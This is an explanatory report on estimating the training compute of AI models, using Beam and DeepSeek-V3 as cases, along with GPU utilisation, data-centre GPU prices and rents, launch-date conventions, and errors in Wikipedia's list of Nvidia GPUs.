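In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI published unusually full records for its first open model, Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion weights for each token. Pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens took 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300s, which combine B300-type GPUs with Nvidia CPUs.

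The operation count is 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as for DeepSeek-V3. The run took 3.2 million GPU-hours, so each GPU averaged 287 TFLOP/s, or 13% of the 2,250 TFLOP/s that Reflection AI uses as the BF16 peak.

Reflection AI reports that utilisation averaged 18% while the run was making progress, but only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that counted towards the final model, a share engineers call goodput. Multiplying the two percentages gives an overall utilisation of 14%. With that figure, the hardware method gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 8% above the count.

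An outsider who knew the GPUs and the dates but not the utilisation, and assumed 40% of peak, would have estimated 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times too high and just over the European threshold. Estimating the number of GPUs from the number of racks would have added another error. Reflection AI used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each of 96 racks for Beam, or 6,144 in total, and kept the rest as spares or for less important jobs. Multiplying 96 by 72 gives 6,912 GPUs, which is 12.5% too many.

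Beam needed 21% more GPU-hours than DeepSeek-V3 for about the same amount of training compute, even though its chips had 2.3 times the 16-bit peak. A forecast based on the two peak figures would have put Beam's GPU-hours at less than half of DeepSeek-V3's. Excluding lost time, Beam used about 2.5 million GPU-hours, still only 7% fewer than DeepSeek-V3. This is partly because Beam used mostly 16-bit arithmetic, while DeepSeek-V3 used mostly 8-bit.

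### What lowers utilisation

A GPU under full load can't sustain the clock rate used to calculate its peak performance, so even perfect software would fall short of that peak. Most of the remaining loss comes from using many GPUs together.

GPUs that share a model have to exchange results. DeepSeek V3 has 58 expert layers, and DeepSeek spread the 256 experts in each layer over 64 GPUs. In each of these layers, 7,168 numbers of 2 bytes each had to be sent to 8 experts for every token. Epoch AI calculates that this comes to about 10^20 bytes over the whole run. At 50 GB/s for each of the 2,048 GPUs, sending them would take 11 days. The results also have to travel back, and the backward pass needs its own exchanges, so communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days the run took.

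DeepSeek avoided this by doing arithmetic and communication at the same time and limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that up to 20 of each GPU's 132 SMs still handled communication instead of the model's arithmetic. Reflection AI had the opposite problem with Beam, where one small program for rescaling numbers occupied so many SMs that communication had to wait. Replacing it shortened each training step by 10%.

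Developers often split a model's layers among groups of GPUs, with each group passing its results to the next. The last group is idle at the start of each training step, until data reaches it, and again at the end, because the backward pass runs in the opposite direction and finishes with the first group. DeepSeek's table of step times lists 2.06 seconds of this idle time in a 19.9-second step, about 10%.

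Training has to keep the intermediate results of each layer until the backward pass uses them. If they don't fit in memory, software discards some and computes them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the arithmetic from 6 operations per weight to 8. MFU counts only the necessary 6, so it couldn't exceed 75% even if the GPU were never idle. A GPU with more memory can avoid some of this recomputation. In a test of DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia's training software, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) had to recompute four kinds of intermediate result on the H100 but only one on the GB200.

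Beam's pre-training stopped and recovered 103 times, about once every 4.7 hours. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the next training step. The GPUs then took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before returning to full speed.

Beam's run lost about 5 of its 21.9 days. Reflection AI used the cluster for something else for 1.7 days, and the other 3.3 were lost to failures, including the work lost since the last saved copy of the model. After the company improved its software, goodput (the share of time spent on useful training) rose from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the run.

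Failures become more frequent as clusters grow, because the failure of any one GPU can stop the run. At Beam's failure rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 17 minutes, which is less time than Beam needed to return to full speed. Developers with clusters of that size must have either much lower failure rates or ways to continue training without the broken parts.

Uneven work slows training because all GPUs have to finish a step before the next can start. If one expert receives more tokens than the others, the GPUs holding the others wait for it. Long documents cause a similar problem, since a token near the end attends to more earlier tokens than one near the beginning. Reflection AI cuts each long document into an even number of pieces and gives every GPU one early piece and one late one.

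Small runs avoid much of this. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which covers a family of Romanian language models, reports 9.06 × 10^21 FLOP from 5,682 H100-hours on four GPUs, or 443 TFLOP/s per GPU, which is 45% of the peak. Utilisation was low for the smallest model, which has 160 million weights, because each step involved so little arithmetic that the fixed overhead of starting and coordinating it took up much of the time.

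### Utilisation across chip generations

Low utilisation does not distort a forecast of growth if utilisation stays the same from one chip to the next. The table gives published utilisation values for recent runs and one test. All percentages are relative to the dense 16-bit peak, even for runs that used FP8. The values for those runs would be half as large relative to the FP8 peak.

| Model | GPU | Arithmetic | Utilisation |
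|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | H100 | 16-bit | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | H800 | mostly FP8 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia software test (2026) | 1,024 H100s | FP8 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia software test (2026) | 256 GB200s | FP8 | 42% |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | A100 | 16-bit | 21% |
| Neurograf v1 (2026) | 4 H100s | 16-bit | 45% |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | 16-bit | 18% |

(The Llama 3.1 figure comes from Meta by way of *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026).)

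The Nvidia software test is the cleanest comparison between generations because it uses the same model on both chips. From Hopper to Blackwell, speed per GPU rose from 368 to 1,048 TFLOP/s, a factor of 2.8, while peak speed rose by a factor of 2.5, so utilisation increased slightly. But the test was short and used carefully tuned software, and the GB200 run was easier because it had only a quarter as many GPUs to coordinate.

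Beam, however, reached 18% utilization on Blackwell, less than half of what Meta reported for Llama 3.1 on the H100. Most of that difference may come from the models rather than the chips. Llama 3.1 uses all its weights for every token, while Beam uses under 5% of its own, so Beam does much less arithmetic per byte it moves between GPUs.

Older utilisation values show no clear direction either. Epoch AI lists 25% for GPT-3 in 2020, between 43% and 52% for a joint team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, which ran on TPUs. Epoch AI reports the only fitted trend, growth by a factor of 1.1 a year, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 1.2, which includes no change. Constant utilisation is a reasonable default for a growth forecast, but utilisation could easily halve within a year or two if developers switch to models with many small experts, or if the forecaster's table switches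 from 16-bit to 8-bit peak performance.

Developers can also choose which peak speed they use to calculate utilisation. Reflection AI uses 2,250 TFLOP/s, the peak of a lower-power B300, which puts Beam's best sustained utilisation at 21%. It would be 19% with the 2,500 TFLOP/s that *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses for a GPU in one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. The same paper divides the speed of FP4 training by the BF16 peak and notes that its "BF16 MFU" can exceed 100%.

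Changes in the numerator can also look like changes in efficiency. When Reflection AI trained Beam on longer texts after pre-training, its reported utilisation fell to 13.7% for texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% for texts of up to 512,000. Part of this fall occurred because Reflection AI's formula leaves out attention, which was only about 2% of the work in pre-training but takes a larger share as texts get longer.

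### How Epoch AI fills in missing values

The makers of the largest models now seldom publish either set of inputs. Epoch AI records a developer's own compute figure if there is one, and otherwise tries counting before the hardware method. It fills the gaps in the hardware method as follows:

- For an unknown chip, it considers who trained the model and when. A Google model probably used the TPUs of its year.
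- For an unknown number format, it goes by date. Models from before 2019 typically used FP32.
- For unknown GPU time, it relies on public information about the developer or on typical runs.
- For unknown utilisation, it uses comparable models from the same period.

When the chip was unknown, an earlier version of the procedure used the average peak performance of the chips in that year's papers. For FP16 in 2019, Epoch AI gave that average as 420 TFLOP/s, although the best Nvidia GPU on sale, the V100, reached 125. Google advertised the same 420 TFLOP/s for a board of four TPU v3 chips, so Epoch AI may have counted a board as one chip. Using this average for a model trained on Nvidia GPUs would have overestimated the compute more than threefold.

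If there is too little information for either method, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then uses the curve to find how much compute the new model's score would normally require. For the leading models of 2024, it used only models about as efficient as Llama 3 or better, since an older model would have needed more compute for the same score. Better data or a better design can also raise a model's scores, which would make the estimate too high. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because that would be circular.

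Each model in the database has one of three confidence labels, which Epoch AI's *Changelog* says have stood for 90% intervals since June 2024.

| Label | 90% interval | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | Everything published, or only utilisation unknown |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | Number format or use of Tensor Cores also unknown |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | Training time and hardware estimated from indirect evidence |

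GPT-4 is in the last group because Epoch AI's estimate relies on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, and a factor of 31 equals just over two years. Errors in individual models partly cancel out in a trend fitted to many models, unless the missing values all come from the same assumption, such as 40% utilisation for models that achieve 20%.

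Beam is a useful test of the "Confident" label. Epoch AI reasons that utilisation is usually between 30% and 50%, so an estimate that lacks only this number should be within a factor of 3 of the true value. For Beam, using the midpoint of that range gives an estimate 3.1 times too high. One result outside a 90% interval doesn't refute the interval, but if models with many small experts usually have utilisations near 15–20%, "Confident" is too optimistic for hardware-based estimates of their training compute.

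### Reinforcement learning

Both formulas assume that the model trains on a fixed set of text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material by making many attempts at a task, such as fixing a program. Software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating a token takes at least 2 operations per weight in use, and training on it takes the usual 6, so the total is about 8 if the model trains on each token once.

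Counting therefore requires the number of generated tokens, which developers rarely publish. For DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, Epoch AI estimated about 2.1 trillion tokens by multiplying about 8,000 training steps by 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer. It also arrived at 8 operations per weight, but by different reasoning, counting 4 for generation because V3's attention takes a lot of compute at that length and 4 for the backward pass. The result was 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the first round of reinforcement learning, just under a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. But the numbers of questions and answers came from an earlier DeepSeek paper. With 512 questions per step, the result would be half as large.

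The hardware method is less accurate for reinforcement learning, because generating text depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calls generation speed a critical bottleneck in this kind of training. GPUs may also sit idle while a program runs its tests on CPUs.

Beam's main reinforcement learning phase used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, a total of 7.1 million GPU-hours and more than twice as many as pre-training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs generated text for each one that trained. If generation takes 2 operations per weight and training takes 6, the generating GPUs made up more than three quarters of the total but did a quarter of the arithmetic, and each achieved between a twelfth and a sixteenth of the utilisation of a training GPU.

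Applying pre-training's overall rate of 14% of peak to all 7.1 million hours gives 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A more careful estimate starts with only the training GPUs, about 1,900 of the 10,500. If they averaged 10% of peak, which lies between the two values for training on longer texts, they performed about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Generation adds a third as much again, for a total of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the first estimate.

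The 10% is a guess. Reflection AI says the model made more than 100 million attempts, so the higher total would mean an average of about 420,000 tokens per attempt, and the lower total about 75,000. The lower figure is more plausible, even for long programming tasks.

Whether a model's training compute includes reinforcement learning depends on the definition used. European rules require providers to count the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Epoch AI lists fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished base model in a distinct phase, in a separate column from the main compute figure. If Beam's reinforcement learning counts as fine-tuning, the main figure leaves out the phase that used most of the GPU-hours.

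## Launch prices and launch dates

Estimating what a training run costs requires a price, and measuring how fast chips improve requires dates. GPU tables often have one column for each. For data-centre GPUs, the price column can contain several kinds of price, and the date column can give the date of the announcement, the first sale or the start of large-scale deliveries.

### Why data-centre GPUs have no clear launch price

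Nvidia announces an official price for each new gaming card. The GeForce RTX 5090, announced in January 2025, had an official price of $1,999. Shops may charge more when a card is scarce, but anyone can look up the official price.

Nvidia typically doesn't publish launch prices for its best data-centre GPUs. Most buyers are companies and distributors that negotiate bulk deals, sometimes for customised products, so Del Sozzo and colleagues call the launch price "more of a theoretical economic notion". They found prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs and had to leave the rest out of their per-dollar analysis.

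Missing prices also affected the technical trends, because a chip needed a known price to count as the leading chip of its year. This made the H100 NVL the leader for 2023. A separate comparison with AMD and Intel ignored price, and its leader was an H100 SXM, whose FP16 peak is 18% higher than the NVL's.

Epoch AI collects launch prices from hardware catalogues, news reports and other documents. It records them without adjusting for inflation and ignores bulk discounts. Its database lists the first A100 at $15,000. Leaving out discounts makes the prices easier to compare, but the companies that train the largest models are the most likely to get discounts. The omission distorts the growth rate of performance per dollar only if the percentage discount changes over time, for example by shrinking during a shortage.

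### Prices for the H100 and Blackwell

| Kind of price | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Official list price | none | none |
| Reported price of one GPU | $25,000–35,000 (July 2026) | about $40,000 (B200, late 2025) |
| Price per GPU, derived from a board of eight | – | about $55,000 (B300, 2025) |
| Hourly rent, market index | $3.28 (September 2026) | $6.75 (B200, September 2026) |
| Hourly rent, large cloud company | about $11 (July 2026) | $14 (B200, early 2026) |

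The H100's purchase price comes from *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), for which Spheron checked resellers' listings more than three years after the chip went on sale, so it is a current asking price rather than a launch price. The B200's price comes from *The Architecture of the Future* on Temple 8, an investor's blog. The investor expected the cost of replacing a B200 to rise during 2026. Del Sozzo and colleagues' data imply a higher B200 price, about $45,000.

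These price ranges are wide enough to change the result of a price-performance calculation. The B200 has 2.27 times the H100's peak FP16 performance. With an H100 at $25,000 and a B200 at $45,000, performance per dollar rises by a factor of 1.26, or 12% a year over two years. With prices of $35,000 and $40,000, it rises by a factor of 2.0, or 41% a year.

The price per GPU in a larger system includes other equipment. Del Sozzo and colleagues approximated the B300's price from Nvidia's eight-GPU board, which also contains the links between the GPUs. A rack adds CPUs, switches, cables and cooling. If a GB200 NVL72 rack, which has 72 GPUs, cost $3 million, for example, the price per GPU would be about $42,000, including a share of that equipment. Comparing this figure with the price of a single H100 card would understate the improvement in performance per dollar.

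A server's price can also rise when its GPUs haven't changed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that, at the start of 2026, contract prices for two common types of server memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised AI server prices by considerably more than their own costs had risen.

Rental prices vary even more. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) reports H100 rates from $1.38 to $12.29 an hour. Google charged $88.49 an hour for a server with eight H100s, or about $11.06 per GPU. Some of the difference reflects service, reliability and the links between servers, but much of it arises because few large customers pay the posted rate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of transactions at smaller cloud companies was $2.74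 an hour, while the median advertised rate was 29% higher, at $3.53.

### Rents in 2025 and 2026

H100 rental prices fell for most of 2025 and then rose sharply. The table shows two series from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The one-year contract prices come from a survey of market participants, and the range covers the middle half of prices. The composite index combines such surveys with prices from cloud companies and marketplaces, and gives more weight to the largest clouds.

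| Period | One-year contract ($ per hour) | Composite index ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 6.62 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 3.60 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.84 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | – |

Smaller companies caused much of the fall in rates in 2025 by cutting theirs to attract customers. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a Financial Times report that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle left their rates largely unchanged.

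The typical one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most observers had expected rents to keep falling as the faster Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI agents, image and video generation, and open models. Higher server prices also led some cloud companies to delay new clusters, which reduced supply. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis sells rental data and helps AI developers find GPUs to rent, so it has a commercial interest in the market, but other indices also show rents rising in 2026.

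The composite index hardly moved over those five months. Cloud companies usually change their rates for renting without a contract only occasionally, so when demand rises, they run out of GPUs before they raise prices. By February 2026, H100s available without a contract had sold out. A forecaster who followed posted rates would have missed most of the increase, because most rental spending is under private contracts.

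Rents for newer chips rose faster. The B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April on the index of Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, according to Tunguz, an investor. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that by 7 September the B200 had reached $6.75 and the H100 had risen 22% in a month to $3.28. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave "implied" prices of $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, which may not be comparable with Ornn's.

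Averages over groups of chips are harder to interpret. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median posted rate for chips released since 2024 rises from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of that rise could come from a changing mix of chips, since the group includes both the B300, which wasn't on sale at the start, and the RTX 5090, a gaming card.

### Launch price as a measure of cost

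A chip's launch price is fixed, but the cost of using the chip changes from month to month. A training run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 40% of their FP16 peak takes about 7 million GPU-hours. That run costs $12 million at the one-year contract rate of October 2025 and $16.5 million at the rate of March 2026.

A new chip's advantage in performance per dollar also changes with rental prices, and a comparison based on launch prices would miss this. In early March 2026, renting a B200 cost only 28 cents an hour more than renting an H200, so the B200 offered twice as much peak FP16 performance per dollar. By late April the gap was $1.80 an hour, and the B200 offered only 1.45 times as much.

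Rents include the owner's profit as well as hardware costs, and that profit grows in a shortage. At $9.52 an hour, a B200 rented out all year would bring in $83,000, about twice its reported purchase price. The purchase price is closer to what a company pays for chips it owns, while a recent contract rate is a better guide for a company that rents them.

The price of AI services is a poor measure of the cost of computing power. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes how the price per token fell during 2026 while GPU rents rose. Cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed token prices down.

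### What the purchase price leaves out

Turning a purchase price into an hourly cost requires assuming how long the chip will be useful. An H100 bought for $30,000 costs $0.86 an hour if the owner spreads the price over four years of continuous use, and $0.57 over six. The investor Michael Burry has argued that large technology companies assume too long a life for their chips, which makes their profits look higher. The rise in H100 rents is evidence against his claim for that chip, although rents could fall again once supply catches up.

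Both figures are well below the $2.35 that a typical one-year contract cost in March 2026, so the chip's own price accounts for between a quarter and just over a third of the rent. The rest covers the server, network, building, power, staff, interest, idle time and the owner's profit.

Power is the easiest of these costs to estimate. According to SemiAnalysis, a 50 MW cluster holds about 24,000 GB300 GPUs, or 2.1 kW for each GPU and its share of the other equipment. That comes to 18,000 kWh over a year of use, which at an assumed 8 cents per kWh costs about $1,500 a year, or $7,300 over five years, compared with a purchase price of about $55,000. An estimate based only on the GPUs' own power ratings would be much too low, since GPUs use only about 40% of the power in AI data centres, according to a figure cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues.

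Networking costs depend on whether the owner plans to do large training runs or only run small finished models, so two companies could pay the same price per GPU and still have quite different costs per GPU-hour. Building and cooling costs depend more on power use than on the number of chips, so they are higher for a B200 than for an H100.

### Announcement, availability and volume shipment

Nvidia usually announces a data-centre GPU months before anyone can use it. First availability is the date the first customers can buy or rent the chip. Volume shipment begins when deliveries are large enough to add noticeably to the world's computing power.

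| GPU | Announcement | First availability | Volume shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | March 2022 | September 2022 | around January 2023 |
| H200 | November 2023 | second quarter of 2024 | second half of 2024 |
| B200 | March 2024 | November 2024 | around January 2025 |

Availability dates are less certain than announcement dates. In September 2022 Nvidia said the H100 was in full production, but its partners planned to ship the first systems in October. Volume shipment dates are even less certain, because Nvidia mostly groups products by generation in its quarterly results. It reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025, but gave no separate figure for the B200.

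Epoch AI defines a chip's launch date as the date when it could first be rented, bought or used for machine learning, not counting pre-orders. Because use counts, the rule also works for chips that a company makes for itself and never sells. The A100's date is 14 May 2020, the day Nvidia announced it. The H100 became available about six months after its announcement, and the B200 about eight months after.

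Even when a calculation uses one kind of date throughout, the growth rate can depend on whether that date is the announcement or first availability. Nvidia announced the A100 and H100 22 months apart, so the 3.2-fold gain between them works out to 88% a year. The chips first became available 28 months apart, which gives 64% a year.

Mixing two kinds of date causes larger errors. The table uses the 2.27-fold gain from the H100 to the B200.

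| H100 date | B200 date | Years between | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Announcement | 2.0 | 51% |
| Availability | Availability | 2.2 | 46% |
| Volume shipment | Volume shipment | 2.0 | 51% |
| Announcement | Availability | 2.7 | 36% |
| Availability | Announcement | 1.5 | 73% |

The differences between these rates compound. Over five years, peak performance would rise 4.7-fold at 36% a year, 7.8-fold at 51%, and more than 15-fold at 73%.

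Del Sozzo and colleagues date chips only by calendar year. A chip from 2022 and one from 2024 could be just over one year or almost three years apart, so a 2.27-fold gain between them could mean growth of anywhere from 32% to 127% a year. This matters little for their main results, because their data cover 18 years. Dating the B300 eight months later would lower annual growth between the C870 and the B300 only from 63% to 60%. Anyone who uses two or three recent chips to judge whether progress is speeding up needs dates accurate to the month.

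First availability is the best date for measuring how fast the top chip on the market improves. It is too early a date for estimating the world's total computing power, since the first customers may receive only a few systems. In the spring of 2026, more than a year after the B200 went on sale, SemiAnalysis found that new Blackwell clusters had lead times into June or July, and that customers had booked all the capacity coming online before August or September.

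## Errors and gaps in Wikipedia's list of Nvidia GPUs

Wikipedia's list of Nvidia GPUs puts launch dates, memory sizes and peak figures for three decades of chips on one page, so it is a natural starting point for forecasters. In the version of 1 December 2026, most of the data-centre rows agree with Nvidia's own figures, but those for the newest chips don't. The list shows the B200 and B300 at about half their actual peak FP16 performance. Anyone who fitted a trend to it would conclude that progress nearly stopped after the H100.

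### What the list covers

The list begins with the STG-2000 and the NV1, two graphics chips from 1995 with about a million transistors each. Tables for gaming, laptop, workstation and data-centre products follow, and the list ends with the processors in game consoles, such as the Nintendo Switch 2. The data-centre table starts about 345,000 characters into the page and has 55 rows, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300.

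Most of the page is for people comparing graphics cards. Its columns include fillrate (the number of pixels a card can draw per second) and the supported versions of Direct3D, Microsoft's graphics programming interface. The page opens with a request that readers not change the tables to match the particular card they own.

The data-centre table has three performance columns: FP16 on the Tensor Cores (with the running total in FP32), ordinary FP32, and FP64. It has no columns for FP8, FP4, link speed or price.

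According to its introduction, the whole list is based on official specifications. But editors seem to have calculated many of the performance figures from core counts and clock rates, because the figures have more digits than Nvidia publishes. A footnote links to instructions for this calculation, but only for the five generations from Tesla to Pascal. Pascal came out the year before the first Tensor Cores, so the instructions don't cover Tensor Core performance, the column that matters most for AI.

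The page has more than 800 numbered notes and references. Many of the older data-centre rows cite Nvidia's board specifications, but the three Blackwell rows cite only TechPowerUp, a hardware website with its own database of graphics cards.

### The Blackwell rows

The table compares the list's FP16 column with Nvidia's dense figures for the main training chips, in TFLOP/s.

| Row | Wikipedia's list | Nvidia | Error |
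|---|---|---|---|
| V100 SXM | 119.2 | 125 | −5% |
| V100 PCIe | 112.2 | 112 | none |
| A100 PCIe | 312.0 | 312 | none |
| H100 PCIe | 756.4 | 756 | none |
| H100 SXM | 989.4 | 989 | none |
| H200 PCIe | 835 | 835 | none |
| H200 SXM | 989 | 989 | none |
| B100 | 131.8 | about 1,750 | −92% |
| B200 | 1,191.2 | 2,250 | −47% |
| B300 | 1,231.8 | 2,250 or 2,500 | −45% or −51% |

The H200 figures are half of the sparse figures on NVIDIA's product page, which are 1,979 and 1,671 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA's page on its eight-GPU boards lists 36,000 TFLOP/s of sparse FP16 for eight B200s, which is equivalent to 2,250 dense TFLOP/s per GPU. Lockwood and the cloud provider Verda also list 2,250.

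The list's 1,191.2 TFLOP/s equals 148 SMs × 4,096 operations per tick × 1.965 GHz. The number of SMs is right, but 4,096 is the H100's rate, and a Blackwell SM does 8,192. The formula also uses the CUDA cores' clock instead of the Tensor Cores' clock, which the same row lists as 1.830 GHz. With both corrections, the formula gives 2,219 TFLOP/s, within 2% of Nvidia's figure.

It isn't clear how the mistake happened. An editor may have reused the H100's rate, or may have counted each of a Blackwell SM's 4,096 multiply-adds per clock cycle as one operation instead of two. Counting only one of the two dies, with 74 SMs at 8,192 operations per cycle, would also give 1,191.2. That seems less likely, because the FP32 figure in the same row, 74.45 TFLOP/s, covers both dies and is right.

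The B300 row repeats the calculation with a clock of 2.032 GHz. It also combines two versions of the B300. The listed power of 1,400 W belongs to the version in the GB300, for which Lockwood gives a dense FP16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s. The version on Nvidia's eight-GPU board has a power limit of 1,100 W and a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s.

Nvidia announced the B100 together with the B200, as a 700 W chip that would fit into servers built for the H100. The list gives the B100 a power of 1,000 W and a throughput of 131.8 TFLOP/s, barely more than the V100's throughput. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* lists the B100 at 3,500 TFLOP/s in dense FP8, which implies about 1,750 TFLOP/s in FP16.

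The B100's figure of 131.8 equals 132 SMs × 1,024 operations per tick × 0.975 GHz. A V100 SM does 1,024 FP16 operations per tick on its Tensor Cores, so an editor may have used that 2017 rate. But 1,024 is also four times the FP32 rate of a B100 SM, and TechPowerUp has used this 4:1 ratio for FP16 on the B200, so the figure may instead be a CUDA core rate entered in the Tensor Core column. The list marks the B100 as "Never Released", so a forecaster should leave it out in any case.

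The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 SXM, but the list's figures imply a factor of only 1.2. Because the B200's power rating is 43% higher, this error makes performance per watt appear to fall by 16%, when it actually rose by 59%.

The next table shows how the errors affect growth rates. Both columns use the list's launch dates but different peak figures. The C870 has no FP16 hardware, so its figure is for FP32.

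| Comparison | Growth per year, list's peaks | Growth per year, Nvidia's peaks |
|---|---|---|
| V100 to H100 | 54% | 53% |
| H100 to B200 | 7% | 36% |
| H100 to B300 | 7% | 27% |
| V100 to B200 | 36% | 47% |
| C870 to B300 | 56% | 61% |

The error makes little difference to the 18-year trend, but it matters most to a forecaster asking whether progress is slowing. Growth slowed after the H100 in both sets of figures, but it appears to have almost stopped only in the list's. Extending the trend from the V100 to the B200 for five more years gives a 4.6-fold gain with the list's figures and a 6.9-fold gain with Nvidia's.

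### Other wrong values

The list gives the H200 a memory bandwidth of 3,360 GB/s, almost the same as the H100's 3,352 GB/s in the same table. The correct figure is 4,800 GB/s, as in the specifications that the computer maker MEGWARE reprints. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in its memory, so the error hides one of its two real improvements.

The H200's wrong bandwidth probably comes from an earlier chip, because the H800's row has the same memory clock and the same 3,360 GB/s. The H200's listed bus width of 5,120 bits also looks wrong. It would mean five memory stacks, and five 24 GB stacks like those in the B200 would hold only 120 GB, less than the H200's 141 GB.

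The list's figure for the V100 SXM is 5% too low because it is based on a clock of 1.455 GHz, while Nvidia's figure of 125 TFLOP/s implies about 1.53 GHz. The references for the V100 are news articles from May and June 2017, when Nvidia was announcing the chip, so the row probably contains an early specification that nobody updated.

The list gives all eight Fermi products the same launch date, 25 July 2011, which can't be right for all of them. One of the list's references, an article about the specifications of the M2050 and M2070, is dated 23 August 2010, eleven months earlier. The M2050 has 1.7 times the FP32 performance of the C1060, which the list dates to April 2009. This is growth of 25% a year if the M2050 launched on the listed date, and 44% a year if it launched around the time of the article.

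Wikipedia's list gives the H800's FP64 performance as 29.65 TFLOP/s, which is what its 132 SMs would reach at the H100's full rate. Nvidia cut FP64 sharply in this export version, so the real figure is much lower. Few people who forecast AI compute will need the FP64 figure, but the error shows that a figure calculated correctly from the core count and clock can still be wrong.

### Missing chips and figures

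The most important missing row is the A100 SXM, the version that mounts on a server board. The list has only the PCIe card, which is rated at 250 W, while the 80 GB SXM module is rated at 400 W. Both have the same peak FP16 performance, so the omission doesn't affect comparisons of speed, but it does distort comparisons of efficiency. Performance per watt rises by only 13% from the A100 PCIe card to the H100 SXM, compared with 81% between the two SXM modules.

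The A100 row also lists two memory sizes, "40 or 80" GB, but only one bandwidth, 1,555 GB/s, which is the figure for the 40 GB version.

The list has no rows for the A800 or H20, so it is a poor guide to the computing power that Chinese companies could buy legally. It includes the H800 but leaves its FP16 cell empty. A reader could use the H100's figure of 989 TFLOP/s, since the two chips have the same FP16 peak.

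The P100's FP16 cell is marked "No", which is strictly correct because the column is for Tensor Cores and the P100 has none. But the chip can do 21 TFLOP/s in FP16 on its CUDA cores, and the table has no column for that figure. A forecaster who substitutes the P100's FP32 figure will find an 11-fold jump to the V100, although FP16 performance rose 5.9-fold.

Rubin is missing too. According to IntuitionLabs, Nvidia said in August 2026 that Vera Rubin was in full production and that several cloud companies had racks running. On 17 November, an editor was consulting sources for a new row on the T40, a little-known Turing card whose launch date the list gives as "Unknown". One of those sources is titled as a T40 product brief, but the linked file's name refers to the P40, an older card.

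The data-centre table has no prices, although the gaming and workstation tables do. This shouldn't count as an error, because Nvidia doesn't publish official prices for its leading data-centre GPUs, and a single figure for each would look more certain than it is.

### Figures that aren't comparable

Nine of the 55 rows describe whole systems with two or four GPUs. The S1070, a server from June 2008, has four GPUs with a combined 2.765 TFLOP/s in FP32. The K40, from October 2013, is a single card with 5.04 TFLOP/s. Performance per GPU grew 45% a year between the two, but comparing the highest figure listed for each year would give only 12%.

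For many older chips, the table gives a range from peak performance at the base clock to peak performance at the boost clock. The K80's range, for example, is 5.591–8.736 TFLOP/s. Software that reads only the first number would put the K80 36% below its boost-clock peak. From the V100 onwards, the table gives only the boost-clock figure, so the same software would switch from base-clock to boost-clock figures in 2017 and overstate growth.

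The list gives usable memory for the B200 (180 GB) but physical memory for the B300 (288 GB), which makes the increase look like 60%. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025), a server maker's data sheet, explains in a footnote that the 288 GB is physical memory and that software can use less. Verda lists 180 GB for the B200 and 270 GB for the B300, and the physical sizes are 192 GB and 288 GB. The increase is 50% by either measure.

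The list also mixes announcement dates with availability dates. It gives the date the H100 was announced, 22 March 2022, but the month the B200 became available, November 2024. This is why growth from the H100 to the B200 is only 36% a year in the table above, even with Nvidia's peak performance figures.

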